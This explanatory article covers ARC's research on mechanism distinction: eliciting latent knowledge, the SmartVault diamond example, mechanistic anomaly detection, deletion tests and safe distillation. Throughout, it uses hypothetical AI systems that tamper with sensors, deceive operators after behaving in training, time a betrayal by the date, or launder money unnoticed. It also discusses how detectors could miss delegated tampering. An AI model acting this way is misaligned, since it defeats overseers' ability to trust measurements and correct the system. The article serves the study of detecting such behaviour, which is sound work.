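# Mechanism distinction: telling whether a model's output comes from a normal or an abnormal mechanism

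## Sensor tampering, and why it should have an unusual cause inside the model

Mechanism distinction means telling whether a normal or an abnormal mechanism produced a particular output of an AI model. A mechanism is the part of the model's computation that explains why the model produced the output. There is no agreed formal definition of a mechanism.

The term comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Paul Christiano of ARC gives an example of one output with two possible mechanisms. A language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model could write the same sentence because it lacks the answer, or because it has the answer and is portraying a character who lacks it.

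ARC is interested in a more dangerous pair of mechanisms. People will judge powerful AI systems by measurements such as camera images and test results, and a system can engage in sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good when the thing being measured is not. ARC hopes that a reassuring measurement has one kind of cause inside the model when it is accurate and another kind when it has been tampered with, and that a method could detect the difference.

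### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the example that ARC has used ever since. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. An AI operates the actuators because no person can do it well enough to stop a sophisticated robber.

The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. A planner searches over many sequences and executes the one whose predicted images look best. People judge how good a sample of the predicted images look, and another model learns to predict their judgements for the rest.

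The evaluators only have to understand the images, not the actions. This means the system can outperform them, but also that a plan can score well without protecting the diamond. Some complicated action sequences keep the robber out. Others lose the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal, or feed the camera a false picture. If both kinds lead to the same predicted images, the planner gives them the same score, and if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, the search may well settle on tampering.

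Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Christiano later added that repeated hardening could yield systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

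### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor seems to contain the missing information already. It correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, so its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes (loosely, the information it uses to make its predictions), not what it predicts a human would think.

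Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so they imagine training the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. They hope that a reporter trained to answer honestly in easy cases will also do so in hard ones.

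To show how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes a simple predictor that reasons with a Bayes net (a graph of variables in which each depends probabilistically on others). The human evaluators have their own Bayes net, with different variables. Two reporters are then possible.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what sits at each point in space, while the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value, so it reports a theft even when the video shows no sign of one.

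The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions. It predicts what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer. If the video would fool the person, the answer is wrong.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers throughout the training set, because it contains only situations in which people can see what is going on. Any loss computed from the answers is therefore the same for both, so the training signal doesn't favour the honest translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes and the translator doesn't.

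Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would find the simulator. They look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, and treat it as a reason to seek a better proposal. But the case does show why checking more answers of the same kind won't separate the two, and why we need something other than the answers to do so.

### Heuristic explanations as the tool

Mechanism distinction looks for a difference in what caused the output. Jacob Hilton of ARC named the idea in an October 2024 overview and defines it as ARC's broad hope that heuristic explanations could help with ELK by making it possible to notice when an "abnormal mechanism" has produced the model's report. His diagram of the research programme has arrows from heuristic explanations to mechanism distinction, then to ELK, then to alignment. Each arrow means only that solving one problem should help solve the next.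 A second branch runs from heuristic explanations to estimating the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Hilton considers the most promising route, and its variant safe distillation are both ways of doing mechanism distinction, so either could fail without ruling out the broader hope.

A heuristic explanation is a hoped-for kind of mathematical account of why a network behaves as it does. It would be weaker than a proof, and an algorithm could find it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the difference from proof with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, yet everyone expects it, because the digits show no structure that would favour one over another. A heuristic explanation similarly starts from a default assumption of no structure, gives a best guess based on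 whatever structure someone has pointed out, and is revised when more turns up. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including incidental ones, and for a large network those bounds become too loose to be useful. Researchers who do interpretability by hand already reason heuristically when they trace a curve-detecting neuron to an earlier curve detector without first proving that no other neuron cancels the connection. But they find their explanations themselves and state them in ordinary language, whereas ARC wants explanations that a computer can find and apply.

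ARC also proposes a way to score such explanations, called surprise accounting, which adds the bits of surprise in the explanation itself to the bits that remain once one has it. Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates with 8 inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the 256 possible inputs give 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit for the explanation and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), for a total of about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other brings the total to 23 bits, all of them in the explanation. The accounting is informal and many details are missing, but it gives some meaning to the claim that one explanation is better than another.

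One commenter on Hilton's overview liked the work on heuristic explanations but objected to putting them at the root of the agenda, a choice the commenter thought rested on "somewhat vague associative arguments". Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and conceded part of it. He was comfortable defending the search for some mathematical kind of explanation, and he considered the particular kind built on assumptions of independence a reasonable best guess. He also thought ARC had in the past focused too much on even more specific requirements.

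### Why tampering should have a different cause

None of this helps unless tampering has a cause of its own. Christiano argues that it does, starting from how much has to go right for a diamond to appear safe. Millions of pixels must form an image of it, cameras at different angles must agree, and the picture must hold steady over time. Something must cause that much agreement. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the predicted readings are normally coherent because the model predicts that the sensors reflect something coherent in the world. Under tampering, they are coherent because someone designed a fiction to look coherent. A model that predicts both cases correctly should therefore reach the same images by different internal paths.

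The relevant explanation here is about the network's weights. The model's training also explains why it predicts steady diamonds, since its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds hold steady, but this explanation doesn't help with any individual new prediction.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a miniature version of the problem. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally. Scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces this correlation. Suppose the model does so by simulating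 the grid from a random start. An explanation of the model then has two main steps: sometimes a glider appears, and usually nothing gets in its way. The test for a new instance is whether both happened in that run of the model. If two separate gliders hit the two sensors with the right timing, the readings are the same, but the instance fails the test.

Ramana Kumar asked in the comments whether the scientists have to understand the explanation. Christiano answered that they don't, although their method must examine the model's internals. This matters for the vault because the predictor may represent the world in terms no person could understand.

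In the vault example, suppose the explanation is that the image is stable because the cameras keep picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames of video, the arrangement of atoms changes but the image doesn't, and only because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because the cameras no longer receive light from the diamond.

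In the hardest version, the robber leaves a perfect replica, with every atom in its proper place, so no later measurement of the object could reveal the theft. Christiano argues that the normal explanation for this arrangement still fails. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because each sits in a potential well, a dip in energy deep enough that small disturbances don't dislodge it. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and it ended in the same arrangement only because someone had engineered it to.

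Christiano goes further and suggests that if a robber's action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond. This definition may be too neat, because it makes an object's history part of what it means for the object to be safe, and people disagree about whether history matters. For example, the same line of thought rules out killing a person and instantly substituting a perfect copy, but a reader of ARC's post on gliders replied that he would find this acceptable. For someone with that view, a detector of unusual causes would raise a false alarm if it flagged the substitution. Christiano's defence is that the semantics don't matter, and that the relevant cases are realistic situations in which people appear to be safe.

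### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

ARC wants to find inputs that the model *handles* differently, so ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data, is not enough. It could flag images of a vault that the owner has repainted in a colour that never appeared in training, even though the predictor may still forecast a diamond because it forecasts that the diamond will stay where it is. It could also miss an action sequence that resembles thousands of harmless ones but happens to loop an old recording into the camera feed.

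A model can also handle two cases differently while using the same parts of the network. Christiano imagines a video predictor whose real aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because accuracy keeps it in use, and its outputs vary with its beliefs about the videos. After deployment it begins to give false answers that serve its aim, and its outputs vary with its strategy. It uses the same world model throughout, but the reason one output differs from another changes, so recording which neurons fire might miss the change.

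### Circuits, not diamonds

Kumar also raised what looks like the most serious objection to the argument so far, in a comment under Christiano's post on anomaly detection. An explanation in terms of weights describes circuits, not diamonds. One account of why the predicted images look safe in training is that there was a diamond in the vault and the cameras worked. Another traces how certain circuits turn inputs into steady images. Both hold in training. On a new input, the diamond might be gone while the circuit account still holds, because what looked like a circuit for object permanence was only a group of parts that behaved that way on the training data. Or the model might have a concept close to "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. In either case, the images would appear for the normal reason according to the explanation, even though the vault was empty.

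Christiano replied that the method would consider many explanations that account for the training behaviour, and raise an alarm if any of them fails to cover the new case. Another commenter worried that if a model had been reasoning deceptively all along, deception would already be part of the normal explanation. In response, Christiano described a model that decides each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and in training always chooses the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" still accounts for all of the training behaviour. It cannot account for the first lie, so the lie triggers an alarm.

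He also asked for a concrete example of what could happen in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and of a circuit that could produce both the ordinary prediction and this one. Even assuming that the model's concepts could be arbitrarily alien, he could not construct one. He excluded cases where the predictor is wrong and the cameras will show an empty pedestal, because further training can correct those.

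The argument depends largely on that last exclusion. A predictor with a crude circuit that copies the diamond from each frame to the next would correctly predict the footage after a perfect swap, and for the usual reason, as Kumar feared. But it would also predict a diamond after a clumsy theft, and that prediction would not match the real footage. A predictor accurate enough to separate successful deceptions from failed ones must be computing something about the deception. Kumar's scenario is therefore hard to sustain for a very good predictor. It remains possible because the relevant computation might be so entangled with the ordinary kind that no explanation could leave it out and still account for the training data.

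Another commenter made the opposite complaint, that the approach is unfalsifiable. The commenter argued that if the predictor "knows" the diamond is unsafe, the usual explanation fails by definition, so no counterexample could exist. Christiano disagreed, saying that people can look for cases in which a model intuitively does know the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. They can also look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper even though no explanation separates the tampering from the normal mechanism, a test that doesn't depend on the word "know". Once they have a working method, they could test it on real models with known differences in mechanism.

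All three tests need a definition of "explanation", and there still isn't one. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the hope of detecting good results that come about for the wrong reasons makes sense in English, but that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for it. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that he still believes explanations will help developers define training objectives by the causes of what they observe. He adds that ARC has spent little time on that use of explanations lately because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

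## Three ways to tell a normal cause from an abnormal one

Even with good heuristic explanations, researchers would need a procedure to decide whether a new output has a normal cause. ARC has worked mainly on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), in which researchers explain a behaviour on trusted data and flag new cases that the explanation doesn't cover. Its researchers have also considered deleting parts of a plan to see whether the cameras start to disagree, and using a slow, trusted model to define the right answer.

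### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The appendix to ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the procedure, which starts with trusted cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe, almost always because it is safe. Even if tampering never happens in these cases, the predictor may give it a small probability. A full explanation of the forecasts will therefore include tampering as one of the reasons, with nothing to mark it as a bad one.

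But people can choose the trusted cases carefully enough to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for at most a small fraction ε of the effect. In the simplest setting, the diamond can look safe for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, and only one of them operates in any given case. A set of reasons is *plausibly good* if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). Any such set could be the complete list of good reasons. The procedure scores a new case by the smallest share of the effect that any plausibly good set explains. If some plausibly good set explains none of it, the score is zero and the procedure raises an alarm.

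Here is an illustration with invented numbers and ε = 0.001.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Probability in trusted cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Result for a new case with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | No | Accepted |
| A familiar defence stops a robber | 0.35 | No | Accepted |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.0005 | Yes | Flagged |
| A rare new defence stops a robber | 0.0004 | Yes | Flagged |

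The probabilities add up to 0.9509, so a plausibly good set can leave out at most 0.001 × 0.9509, or about 0.00095. Both common reasons are far too probable to omit, but the set can omit tampering, the rare defence, or both. If a new plan works by tampering, the set without tampering explains none of the effect, so the plan scores zero. A plan that uses the rare defence also scores zero, although the diamond is safe.

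Changing ε doesn't help in this example. To catch tampering, ε must be large enough that a set can omit a reason whose probability is 0.0005, but then a set can also omit one whose probability is 0.0004. The procedure separates common reasons from rare ones, so it is a good test for tampering only when the good reasons are common.

In a more extreme case from ARC, ε is one in a billion and the predictor has a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. The procedure then can't tell any single kind from tampering. ARC considers such errors mild as long as new cases resemble the trusted ones. The owner could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that succeed for a mix of reasons closer to the mix in training.

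The procedure must also restrict how an explanation can be divided. Choosing a subset of the explanation should be like picking terms from a sum. If one could arbitrarily choose which individual cases a subset covers, one could always find a subset that omits only the current case and still covers nearly all of the training data, so every new case would trigger an alarm.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give a semi-formal version that applies to any trained network. It uses a heuristic estimator G, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. Let M be the network, L its loss (a measure of how badly it does), and D the distribution of training inputs. The first step is to find a set of arguments Π for which

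G( E_{x∼D}[L(x, M(x))] | Π )

is low. With no arguments, G should expect M to do as badly as a network with random weights, so a low estimate means that Π explains why M does well. Now take a new input x\* on which M again has a low loss, and compute G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π). If this estimate is also low, the old reasons cover the new success. If it is high, M has succeeded for some reason that Π doesn't contain. Their example is a financial assistant that does well in training by making good decisions, and then does well on a new case by laundering money in a way the loss function fails to notice.

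They consider how to find Π one of the hardest questions for this approach, and hope that gradient descent could learn it while training M. Existing detectors don't use such a Π. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found no detector that was effective across all the models and tasks they tried.

### False alarms

How much the rare defence matters depends on how far new cases differ from the trusted ones. Mark Xu of ARC discussed this in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose all cases come from one fixed distribution and a million of them are known to be clean. A detector could then list every mechanism that occurs in the million and flag any case that uses a mechanism not on the list. Its false-alarm rate would be around one in a million, because a harmless mechanism much more common than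 that would probably be on the list already. People could inspect each flagged case and, if its mechanism is harmless, add that mechanism to the list.

Xu hopes this would catch an AI that waits to turn against people. For example, the AI might check the date before each action and plan to turn against people from day 50, while its training covers only 40 days. The result of the check never varies in training, like the decision to tell the truth in Christiano's example of a deceptive model, so the first change raises an alarm. But a harmless model that has only seen dates before 2024 also contains a value that was constant in training and changes on New Year's Day, so it would raise an alarm too.

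Some novelty, like the repainted vault, should be harmless because the model handles it in the old way. Other situations require new behavior. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to do whatever it takes to deflect it, but doing so may be as unlike its training as using the meteor as a distraction to start a rebellion. Filan said he wasn't sure what notion of a mechanism would separate these two responses.

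Replying to Christiano's 2022 proposal, the commenter Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want things to happen for unusual reasons. If an AI designs a drug for a cancer that nobody can yet cure, there are no earlier successes to compare the drug with, so we can't ask whether it works for the normal reason. Vaniver accepted that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might still have a normal reason, but doubted that this would extend to cases like designs for a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to collect its energy).

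Christiano agreed that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may actually be healthy for a novel one. He had a possible way to separate the two, though he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in that solution. He argued that detecting deception and eliciting latent knowledge are hard and useful problems even when no novel mechanism is involved, and that researchers are unlikely to make much progress on the novel cases before they solve the simpler ones. ARC adds that a system that avoids some kinds of novel mechanism could still be superhuman, because it could carry out plans that no person understands as long as the diamond shows up on camera in the usual way. If the aim is only to catch a model that betrays its operators, it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and have people look at it.

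That last option depends on how many alarms there are. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the usual reason while excluding tampering. According to him, others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them only in outlandish situations. He suspects that a somewhat different drill might be enough to cause one. He also doubts that the disagreement means much yet, since nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

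Developers also cannot solve this by broadening what counts as normal. Matolcsi points out that an AI that is always scheming behaves well and betrays for the same broad reason, to gain power in the long run. Christiano's argument that the first betrayal would stand out assumes that the AI always behaves in training. If it has already committed small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, its decision to behave was never constant. Matolcsi thinks it may be impossible to collect data that is both varied enough to be useful and free of such acts.

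### Using two sensors

Christiano's repair tries to pick out the safe diamond itself, whatever kept it safe. ARC doesn't think this is possible with a single sensor, because nothing distinguishes "the diamond is safe" from any other event in the chain that leads to the reading. Suppose the vault has two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops a robber, the safe diamond causes both sensors to give good readings. If a robber takes the diamond and covers up the theft, he has to fool both sensors, because there is no safe diamond to produce good readings. The idea is to look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet, and to check that it is the usual one.

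Xu gave a numerical example in the interview with Filan. If the diamond is there in half of the training cases, each sensor detects it half the time. Two independent sensors would both detect it 25% of the time, but these two do so 50% of the time, and the diamond is the normal cause of the difference.

The procedure now has to explain why both sensors look good together. As before, it considers every set of reasons that explains nearly all of this effect in training, and finds how little of the effect such a set could explain in the new case. But now the set must also explain each sensor's reading *separately* in the new case.

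Xu's example has five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Pulling levers 1, 2 and 3 together builds a wall that stops the robber. Pulling levers 4 and 5 tampers with the sensors: lever 4 switches on the first and lever 5 switches on the second. Tampering costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan will select tampering. Neither plan occurred in training, and the original procedure would flag both.

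With the extra condition, the wall case passes the test. A set of facts must include that the wall stopped the robber to explain why the camera shows a diamond. It must also include that a safe diamond makes both sensors look good to cover the training data. Together these facts imply the joint reading, so it needs no further explanation.

A set can include the effects of levers 4 and 5 on their own sensors and still assume that the two faults never coincide. If they coincide in one training case in a thousand, this assumption barely reduces how much the set explains in training. But the set can't explain the joint reading in the new case, so the procedure flags the plan.

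Xu admitted that this can sound absurd, because if each sensor is on, it follows that both are. He hopes that an explanation need not make this deduction unless it includes a reason for the two to go together. Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, since the AI wants both sensors to show a diamond. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an explanation has to describe what the action does to each sensor, but he conceded that this part was confusing. In ARC's version, one robber's tampering does affect both sensors. The explanation keeps both effects and drops only the link from variation in tampering to the correlation between the sensors. That link contributes almost nothing in training.

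The repair therefore needs explanations that can be split into pieces this small. ARC thought this plausible for cumulant propagation, a simple method of estimating how averages and correlations carry through a computation, but it had mostly set the repair aside until it knew more about what explanations look like. The repair also defines "safe" in terms of a particular set of sensors. If someone adds a sixth camera to a vault with five, Xu expects the AI to ignore the new camera until people collect trusted data that includes it.

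*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a related test in an appendix that draws on ARC's ideas. The test imagines a helper, Rob the Robot, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted data. Rob traces how the predictor arrived at the first measurement and tries to deduce the others. If the diamond is there, he recognises the step that computes its presence and expects the other measurements to agree. If someone has tampered with the first measurement, the computation looks strange to him and he can't say what the others will show. This works only if the predictor uses the same shared computation of whether the diamond is there on both trusted and unfamiliar cases. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that it would.

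### Deleting part of the plan

The deletion test also relies on agreement between sensors, but it changes the plan instead of the explanation. Matolcsi describes sensor tampering as fragile. Suppose a plan steals the diamond and then fakes the feeds of two cameras. If the step that fakes the second feed is deleted, one camera shows a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. In a plan that doesn't tamper with the cameras, deleting the step that locks the door may let the robber get the diamond, but then both cameras show that it is gone.

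The test would give the predictor an initial situation and various parts of a proposed plan. If the predictor forecasts an incoherent picture for any part, the plan probably involves tampering. Unlike MAD, the test doesn't require the plan to resemble anything in training. The nanobot defence could pass, because a half-finished version would just lose the diamond.

Roger and colleagues described an earlier form of the idea in the same appendix. They noted that a failed attempt at tampering might leave evidence, such as two cameras that disagree or footage that looks fake, whereas poor execution of an honest plan makes a consistently bad result more likely. Nobody can rerun reality with a worse version of the plan, so the predictor would have to forecast this evidence. They didn't know how best to use the idea or whether it was fully coherent, and they warned that some failed tampering might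 leave no evidence.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but raises several problems. One is that the plan may be in a machine language that no person can read, so it isn't clear what counts as a part of it. People could still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the AI's internal activations and watch for signs of deception. He considers such experiments very promising but sees little connection between them and heuristic explanations. Another problem is that a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets that could be deleted. This worries him less, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.

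Delegated tampering is harder to detect. The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. If half of this plan is missing, the helpers may never start, and all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If they do start, they may finish the job, and all the cameras will show it in place. Both results are coherent, so the test misses the tampering.

One response is to delete parts of the *explanation* of why the plan works, such as the fact that the helpers will deal with the second camera. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work. The explanation for an honest plan includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the picture would stay coherent without them. He says he may be misunderstanding ARC's proposal, and that a better version based on explanations may exist.

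The test can also wrongly flag an honest plan. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake both camera feeds, and the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If we delete the step that protects the second camera, the robber takes it over. The cameras may then disagree, in which case the test flags the AI for tampering it was trying to prevent. Roger and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges it but has no solution. This gap is serious because any robber able to steal the diamond has a reason to tamper with the cameras too.

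### Safe distillation

MAD and the deletion test both have to infer what counts as abnormal. Safe distillation assumes that people can already settle this using a slow model T, which they trust, perhaps because it reasons at length in a way they can check. They train a faster model U to do the same tasks, but worry that U gives good answers only during training. An anomaly is then a case in which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to find such cases in about the time it takes to run U, since running T every time would lose the speed gained by using U.

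In theory, this removes the false-alarm problem. If T would also have chosen the nanobot defence, U's choice is not an anomaly, however strange it looks. Christiano also describes a use for the alarms: the trusted process checks only the flagged cases, and its answers become new training data for the fast model.

The method could work in principle because U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere in U, even when U decides to give a different one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues write this down with the same estimator G as before. In terms of T and U, the first step is to find arguments Π for which

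G( E_{x∼D}[‖U(x) − T(x)‖²] | Π )

is low, which means that Π explains why the two models give similar answers in training. For a new input x\*, the detector runs U, records its internal computation, and calculates

G( T(x\*) | Π, the record of U's computation on x\* ).

This estimates the trusted answer without running the trusted model. If the reason for their agreement still holds, the estimate will be close to U's answer. If it doesn't, the estimate may differ from U's answer, and a difference is treated as a warning.

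The formula leaves open how to find Π, and Matolcsi doubts that having T makes this any easier. The rough idea when he was at ARC was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role, and so find the parts of U that predict T's answer. In his chess counterexample, T is exhaustive minimax search, which finds the best move by working through every possible continuation and takes exponential time. U is a strong neural network that picks moves quickly. The two often choose the same move, and the detector must flag when U deliberately plays a bad one. Matolcsi can't imagine what in the network's activations would correspond to the parts of the search.

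He is still worried about more realistic pairs. U might answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web and consults people. An explanation of why they agree would have to include facts about what a web search tends to return, and analyzing the two networks couldn't supply those facts. He concludes that T makes the question clear, but that researchers still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples, as in general MAD.

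The chess example is a strong objection to matching the two models part by part. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which only requires some explanation of why the answers agree. That explanation could describe how the network recognises good positions without following the search. But it would also have to connect those positions to the result of the full search, and the formula doesn't specify how.

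## Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

These methods all require an efficient procedure that can distinguish which of two mechanisms produced a given output, which Christiano calls a discriminator. In a 2022 post for ARC, he described the organisation's "plan A" as the conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms have a discriminator. For example, if a function f outputs 1 on two different inputs for clearly different reasons, the conjecture implies that a procedure can detect the difference in a reasonable time.

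Christiano guessed there was maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, but he gave that little weight. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks, and a claim that broad is probably false. A counterexample is also hard to search for without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", and easy to dismiss by deciding afterwards that its mechanisms weren't really distinct.

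A calculation can depend on a structure without making it explicit. This is a reason to doubt one intuition in favour of the conjecture, that a hidden structure can't affect a circuit's output without leaving a detectable trace. Suppose a company has as many jobs as workers, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. We can make a grid of workers and jobs, with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. If the determinant of the grid (a number that a computer can quickly calculate from the entries) isn't zero, it is possible to give every worker a different suitable job, but the calculation doesn't show who should do which job.

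### A hard case from number theory

Christiano's best example of two mechanisms that are hard to tell apart comes from the Fermat primality test. To test a number n, we pick a random smaller number a and find the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when n is enormous. Every prime passes, almost every other number fails, and most of the exceptions fail when tested with a second random a. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

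The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Let p be 3, 11 or 17. If p does not divide a, then a raised to any multiple of p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, so both remainders are 0.

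The same output therefore has two mechanisms, and ARC maps them onto sensor tampering. Here is the mapping in terms of the vault.

| Primality testing | Sensor tampering |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera |
| People explain the passes with the concept "prime" | People explain the images with the concept "the diamond is safe" |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
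| A search looks for a number that passes and has some further property P | A planner looks for a feasible plan with good predicted images |

A random number that passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime. But suppose someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has some property P. If P is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number, a composite that passes the test. In the same way, tampering could be almost absent from ordinary data and still be what the planner finds.

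One commenter thought this was a problem of capability, not alignment, because an AI can't recognise an exotic form of interference it has never encountered, and more data would fix this. Christiano replied that a planner can't exploit interference that its predictor fails to forecast. He is worried about a predictor that correctly forecasts that tampering will succeed, using the same rules it learned in training, but has nothing in it that distinguishes tampering from safety. Similarly, the Fermat test passes the composite number 561 by the same arithmetic as it passes the prime 563.

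Still, primality testing isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test starts from the fact that 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 on division by 561 and keeps halving the exponent. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two factors. Here the factors are 66 and 68, and 561 divides neither, so it isn't prime. Its prime factors 3 and 11 divide 66, and 17 divides 68.

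The case still worries Christiano because nobody knows how to get from the Fermat test to the Rabin-Miller test automatically. Gradient descent might find the Fermat test and miss Rabin-Miller, a better but more complex test. People also missed it for many years, until the 1970s. A general method for improving the Fermat test would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano thinks would be very hard.

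He has slightly more hope for a randomised version of another test, AKS. If n is prime, it divides every coefficient in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ except the first and last. For example, (a + X)³ = a³ + 3a²X + 3aX² + X³, and 3 divides both middle coefficients. A large n would give far too many terms, so the test keeps the expression short by setting Xʳ = 1 for some small r. Composite numbers then fail the test with high probability.

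This looks a little like the Fermat test with part of it replaced by an unknown. Christiano imagined specifying a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and adding an instruction to randomise them. If this specification took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, training could plausibly find the stronger test as quickly as the weaker one. He had no such scheme, but said finding one would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture, because he had chosen primality as the case that seemed most hopeless.

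### A discriminator may exist where nobody can find it

A commenter pointed out that the conjecture could mean either of two things. *Existence* means that a given model has an efficient discriminator, an algorithm that takes an input and outputs which mechanism the model used on it. *Findability* is the stronger claim that an efficient algorithm can take the model itself and output such a discriminator. Developers need findability, because they must have the discriminator to protect a vault with it. In primality testing, the discriminator exists, but no known general method would have produced it.

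Christiano replied that obfuscated circuits make findability, taken literally, implausible. Suppose someone writes a program that can output "safe" for two different reasons, and then scrambles the code. A discriminator exists, because running the original program shows which branch produced the answer. But someone with only the scrambled code may have no efficient way to find this out.

Mike Winer of ARC notes in his 2026 overview of its research that most cryptographers believe such scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

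Christiano doesn't consider this fatal, because something has to produce the scrambled circuit. He argues that the plain version is just as easy to find, so if gradient descent can find the scrambled circuit, it can find the plain one too. He therefore weakens findability by allowing the method an extra input, called advice, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the model. He admits that this wasn't quite the right formulation. He also kept working on existence, partly as an easier warm-up and partly because understanding why discriminators always exist would probably give hints about how to find them.

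Winer proposes to get the advice during training, by recording the new structure that enters the weights each time the model learns something. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The record would include this fact, so an estimate of a plan's harm could take it into account even if no person knew it. Winer thinks extracting every such fact from the finished model would be infeasible, but collecting them all during training is probably possible.

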